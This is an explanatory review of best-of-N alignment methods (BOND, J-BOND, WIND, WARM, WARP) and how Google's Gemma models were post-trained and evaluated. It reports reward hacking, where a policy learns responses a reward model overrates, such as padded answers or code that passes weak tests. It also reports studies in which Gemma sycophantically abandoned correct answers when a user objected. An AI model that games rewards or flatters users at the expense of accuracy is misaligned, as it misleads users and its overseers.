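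Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found essentially the same equivalence at about the same time. They also proved that best-of-N achieves the highest possible win rate against the original model for a given KL. Unlike BOND, their training method combines supervised fine-tuning on the best of the N responses with direct preference optimization on pairs of the best and worst responses. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate RL stage. The resulting models often won against the original, and their responses changed little in other ways.

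The log quantile depends only on how responses rank, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't change it. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, together with the emphasis on avoiding bad responses, makes BOND more resistant to reward hacking, but their experiments don't test this conjecture. Ranks do offer some protection, because a response overrated by 20 points gains no more than one overrated by 2 if both come first. Best-of-N also can't make any response more than N times as likely.

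Errors in the reward model's ranking can still carry over to the policy. Suppose the SFT model writes a certain padded response 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly ranks it above everything else. Best-of-N returns that response whenever it appears among the N draws, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 4% for N = 4, 47% for N = 64 and over 99% for N = 512. Biases shared by the reward models that WARM averages, such as favoring longer responses, cause this kind of error, and averaging doesn't remove them.

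### From BOND to J-BOND

KL is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far the policy is from the best-of-N distribution. The forward KL, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over best-of-N's responses and is large if the policy rarely produces some of them. Minimizing it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N samples, which can leave the policy spread over too many responses. The backward KL, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's responses and is large if best-of-N would rarely return them. Minimizing it amounts to REINFORCE with the log-quantile reward, which can make the policy collapse onto a few responses. BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence.

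Sessa and colleagues first tested BOND on XSum summaries, with a T5 policy, an entailment reward, and N set to 4, 8 or 16. Training on an equal mixture of forward and backward KL reduced both divergences, which training on either one alone did not. The mixture raised the reward quantile about as much as backward KL did, and more than forward KL. The team estimated quantiles from 16 extra responses per prompt, but a trained quantile predictor worked about as well with only one.

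A large N increases the computation BOND needs, because every forward sample takes N generations, and it magnifies errors in the estimated quantile. For N = 16, mistaking the 90th percentile for the 95th more than doubles a response's target probability. The team therefore applied BOND repeatedly with small values of N. In each round, the policy learns the best-of-2 distribution of an anchor, then becomes the new anchor. Three rounds are equivalent to best-of-8, because each round squares the probability p that a response falls at or below a given score, so p becomes p², then p⁴, then p⁸.

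This equivalence assumes the policy learns each round's target perfectly. On XSum, the repeated version kept improving after the fixed-N versions had levelled off, with essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL. But repetition removes the fixed limit on how much more likely an overrated response can become, because the effective N keeps growing.

J-BOND is the practical version of BOND. For each prompt, it generates one response from the policy and two from the anchor. The forward part fine-tunes the policy on the better of the two anchor responses. In the backward part, the policy's response gets a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is about −0.69, which equals its log quantile, log 0.5. The anchor is a moving average of the policy, as in WARP,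 and an optional extra KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the anchor.

On Gemma 7B, the moving-average anchor gave the same rewards as an anchor that jumped to the current policy every 50 steps, but with a much lower KL. An equal mixture of forward and backward KL again gave the best trade-off. On Gemma 2B, a faster anchor raised reward sooner, and the extra penalty slowed the policy's drift and improved the trade-off.

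J-BOND also reached higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE did with any of four KL penalty strengths (β) from 0.001 to 1. Developers using J-BOND don't have to choose β in advance. They have to decide when to stop training, though, because nothing in J-BOND pulls the policy back to the original SFT model.

The team therefore also had Google's Gemini compare responses, on the same scale as in the WARP experiments. Against Mixtral, J-BOND scored 0.07 and standard RLHF 0.04. Against two versions of Mistral 7B, its lead over RLHF was only 0.02 and 0.01. On benchmarks, J-BOND scored 54.2 against RLHF's 45.4 on GSM8K, and 31.2 against 26.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its gains were smaller, at about one point, on MATH and on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These results are for the best checkpoint from each method.

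It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from imitating best-of-N. The standard RLHF baseline had a fixed anchor, and WARP's experiments had shown that a moving anchor helps by itself. In those experiments, REINFORCE with a moving anchor also scored 0.07 against Mixtral, although scores from the two papers may not be strictly comparable. A REINFORCE baseline with the same moving anchor would have been more informative.

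The team also compared J-BOND with vBoN, a concurrent method that minimizes only the backward KL, for a fixed N. J-BOND had the better trade-off at every N they tried, from 4 to 512. But they had replaced vBoN's many-sample quantile estimate, which needed too much compute at this scale, with J-BOND's rough one. The result may therefore not apply to vBoN as published.

### Faster WIND

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive" because each round needs several samples per prompt. They found that repeated best-of-N converges to the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each maximizing the logarithm of its chance of beating the other. If nothing keeps the policy close to the starting model, it ends up giving only the responses the reward model ranks highest. Mixing some of the starting model into each round makes the end point less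 extreme.

WIND (win rate dominance) drops the logarithm, which makes the game easier to solve and barely changes the solution if the KL penalty is weak. Each update needs only two responses per prompt. Yang and colleagues proved that the method converges, but their error bound includes a term 2δ/β, where δ is the judge's largest error on any pair of responses. If a reward model ranks even one pair backwards, δ is 1, so this guarantee doesn't protect against wrong rankings either.

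The WIND paper compared WIND with its own variant of J-BOND on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. WIND scored higher on GSM8K (77.2 to 76.1), on the commonsense test HellaSwag (79.3 to 77.4) and on MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10 by GPT-4 (8.20 to 7.78). The two were level on MMLU. WIND's MT-Bench score rose each round while the J-BOND variant's fell, and WIND also took less time to generate its training data.

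The complaint about computation applies more to the early BOND experiments, which used 16 extra samples per prompt, than to J-BOND, which needs three responses to WIND's two. The J-BOND variant also ran in code written for another method, so the implementation may partly explain its weaker scores.

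## How the methods were used in Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The WARP and BOND papers used Gemma 7B for experiments, and the Gemma team later used the methods to train new releases. The team's technical reports name the methods but don't include measurements of what each one contributed.

### The recipes

*Gemma* (2024) describes the team's first recipe, for models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning used English prompts and responses, some from people and some synthetic. The team then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to human preferences and trained the policy with what it called only "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm". A larger model compared the policy's responses with those of a baseline model, which helped the team choose settings and limit reward hacking. The paper's account of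 this training mentions neither model merging nor WARM, although the WARM paper was already public.

Gemma 2 came in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, most of the responses came from a teacher, a larger model that the smaller one (the student) learns from. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the team also used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get from copying finished answers.

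The RL algorithm was similar to the previous one, but the new reward model was about ten times the size of the policy and geared more towards long conversations. The team then averaged models from runs with different hyperparameters, citing WARP. This matches WARP's general idea more than its procedure. The team doesn't mention a moving anchor, spherical interpolation or a step back towards the starting model. It also doesn't mention WARM or BOND.

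The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training that combined distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher with an RL phase based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. It doesn't explain the improvements.

Besides using WARM reward models trained on human feedback, the team rewarded code based on the results of running it and math answers based on whether they matched the known solution. These rewards prevent some kinds of reward hacking, because making a wrong math answer longer or more flattering doesn't make it correct. They don't help with advice or essays, which have no answer key, and bad code can still receive a reward if the tests are weak. The team doesn't give the relative weights of the different rewards.

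A reward based only on whether the answer is correct also affects how BOND learns. J-BOND penalizes a response only if it scores below both anchor responses. If the anchor solves a hard problem 10% of the time, both anchor responses are right only 1% of the time, so J-BOND almost never penalizes a wrong answer. At least one anchor response is right 19% of the time, and J-BOND fine-tunes the policy on the better one. The policy would therefore learn hard problems mostly by imitating rare successes, though Gemma 3's version may handle this differently.

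Gemma 3n, a variant for phones and other small devices, seems to have no technical report. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cites only a web page for it. The report describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It doesn't mention WARM, WARP or BOND, though Gemma 4 probably still uses some version of them.

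The Gemma team has trained every generation of the model on examples that encourage it to attribute claims to its context, hedge and refuse. The team found that these examples improved factuality without making the model worse at other things.

### Results across releases

Human raters preferred each early release to its predecessor or to a rival model. Gemma 1.1 7B, an update to the first release, won 61.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts, counting ties as half, and 63.5% on about 400 safety prompts. The 2-billion-parameter model won only 45% on instruction following but 60.1% on safety.

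For Gemma 2, the team compared its models with OpenAI's GPT-4o on safety. Gemma 1.1 7B won 42.8% of the comparisons, and the three Gemma 2 models won between 55% and 58%, with the 27B model slightly below the two smaller ones. Raters also held conversations averaging 8.4 user turns and scored their satisfaction out of 5. Gemma 1.1 7B got 3.32, Gemma 2 2B got 3.64 and Gemma 2 9B got 4.04.

Results were less favorable on ToxiGen, an automated test. Average toxicity rose from 29.6 for the smallest Gemma 1.1 model to 48.3 for the smallest Gemma 2 model, and it was nearly the same for Gemma 1.1 7B (38.8) and Gemma 2 9B (39.3).

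On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, Gemma 3 27B scored 1338 and Gemma 2 27B scored 1220. Under the Elo rating system, that 118-point gap means Gemma 3 should win about 66% of the time. Gemma 4 31B later scored 1451 to Gemma 3 27B's 1366, which implies a win rate of about 62% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3's score had changed by then, so only scores from the same date are comparable. Some of Gemma 2's training prompts came from LMSYS-chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations from the group behind the Arena, which may have helped it with Arena users in particular.

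These gains can't be credited to any single method, because each release changed the pre-training, data, teacher and RL together. Separating their effects would take an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports only include ablations of architecture, pre-training and image handling. In one ablation, learning from a 7B teacher during pre-training raised a 2B model's average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. No report compares a model with and without WARM, WARP or BOND.

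The closest substitute is to compare the models before and after post-training. The Gemma 3 report has both sets of scores for the 27B models.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2, pre-trained | Gemma 3, pre-trained | Gemma 2, post-trained | Gemma 3, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.6 | 82.6 | 91.1 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 51.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 87.8 |
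| MBPP (short programs) | 60.8 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 74.4 |

Gemma 3 was slightly worse than Gemma 2 on HumanEval before post-training and 36 points better afterwards. Its lead on MATH grew from 8 points to 33. Post-training therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement on these two tests, although some abilities from pre-training may only show up after post-training, and the test conditions weren't identical.

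Even so, the jump is weak evidence for the effect of WARM, WARP and BOND, because post-training also included a new round of distillation and rewards aimed at math and code, either of which could explain it. Where those rewards were less relevant, the gains were often smaller. The 27B model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 9.2 to 10.0, and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 91.1 to 90.4.

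The safety reporting has become less detailed. For Gemma 2, the team published results on hacking, self-replication and persuasion. The 27B model solved 34 of 76 relatively easy hacking challenges and completed none of ten self-replication tasks. After a friendly role-play with it, 80 of 100 participants said they felt a personal connection. For Gemma 3, the team ran a "streamlined" set of evaluations and described the rate of policy violations as low, without giving a figure. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes major improvements in every category of content safety but doesn't quantify them.

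### Independent tests of Gemma's behavior

Google also releases the base models, the versions before post-training, so outside researchers can check what post-training changed. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested models for language that resembles emotional distress. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to it. Post-training made it more common in Gemma and less common in the other two. In a post of the same name about the study, they reported that 35% of Gemma 27B Instruct's responses showed high frustration, compared with below 1% for other model families.

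The behavior was easy to suppress. Direct preference optimization on just 280 pairs of responses to math problems cut its rate from 35% to 0.3%, which suggests that Google's post-training hadn't targeted it. It is less clear whether the extra training removed the underlying tendency or only stopped the model from expressing it.

The comparison suggests that the cause lies in post-training but doesn't show which part. Soligo has said the cause is hard to establish without access to the training details. It could be the RL phase or distillation. Soligo and colleagues found similar instability in Google's Gemini models, and a student model can pick up its teacher's behavior. But the distillation explanation is a guess, since the Gemma 3 team doesn't identify the teacher.

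Gemma 4 seems to have improved. Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, tried several ways to provoke the same frustration, but none worked. The Gemma 4 report, which came out a few months after the original study, doesn't discuss the behavior, so it isn't clear whether Google fixed it deliberately.

Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, have given mixed results. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 factual and 3,000 opinion items. In one factual item, the user claims that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, the assistant corrects this, and the user simply objects. Gemma then apologized and described itself as "malfunctioning". Excluding responses that fit neither category, Gemma was sycophantic on 74.0% of the factual items and Llama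 on 33.6%. On the opinion items, Gemma was sycophantic on 25.9% and Llama on 44.0%.

Gemma 2 27B also did better than Qwen 3 32B in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which tested how often models sided with a user's opinion. Each of the 300 philosophy questions stated the user's view and offered two answers. Gemma sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. But Gemma also had a strong bias towards whichever answer came first. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would side with the user 50% of the time, regardless of the user's opinion. This bias may explain part of Gemma's lower rate.

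Those two studies compare Gemma with other developers' models, which differ in much more than post-training. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) includes a comparison with base models. When users pressed an unethical view for up to five turns, base models generally held out longer than their instruction-tuned versions. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, held out for an average of 1.77 turns before post-training and 1.32 after it. Gemma was the exception, so its post-training doesn't seem to have made it give in sooner on this test.

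Giving in to a bare objection, as Gemma did over the Nile, is common in post-trained models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed 13 versions of OLMo, Llama, Tülu, Qwen and Mistral models through their training. The base models largely kept their answers when a user objected, while every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. The study didn't include Gemma, but it shows that models from several developers, trained with different recipes, can develop this behavior. WARM, WARP and BOND are therefore not needed to explain Gemma 3's 74%, though they evidently didn't prevent it. If human raters tend to prefer an assistant that backs down, that preference would be another shared bias WARM can't average out.

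### Gemma today and its contributors

Gemma 4 is still the current generation. Google announced it on April 2 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license (*Gemma 4*, 2026), and Google DeepMind's official documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still featured it in late November. A laptop-sized model followed in June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). By August, Gemma models had passed one billion downloads, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). The newest addition, CellGemma, builds on Gemma 4 to predict how cells respond to drugs. Razzaq (2026) covered it at the start of December in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*.

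In June, Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd on the Arena, the highest of any open model that uses all of its parameters for every word. The best open model overall, GLM 5.1, scored 1475 to Gemma's 1451 but has 744 billion parameters, about 24 times as many. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 1508.

The Gemma 2 contributor list names Dadashi as one of three technical leads, alongside Kathleen Kenealy and Alek Andreev. Léonard Hussenot was a core contributor. Dadashi, Hussenot, Andreev and Cassidy Hardin were technical leads for Gemma 3. Armand Joulin was the overall lead for both releases. The Gemma 4 list names no leads and includes Dadashi, Hussenot and Joulin among the core contributors.

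These lists don't specify who did what. According to Dadashi's own homepage, Dadashi led the post-training of Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 3n. Gemma 4 isn't mentioned there, but that probably means little because the available version of the page predates that release.

The lists also show a close overlap between the people who developed the methods and those who worked on Gemma. Alexandre Ramé, who led WARM and WARP, was a co-first author of the Gemma 3 report, and Pier Giuseppe Sessa, who led BOND, was a co-first author of the Gemma 2 report. All seven WARM authors are in the Gemma 3 list. These researchers were well placed to judge whether their methods worked at full scale, but their decision to use them is weaker evidence that the methods work than adoption by an unconnected team would be.
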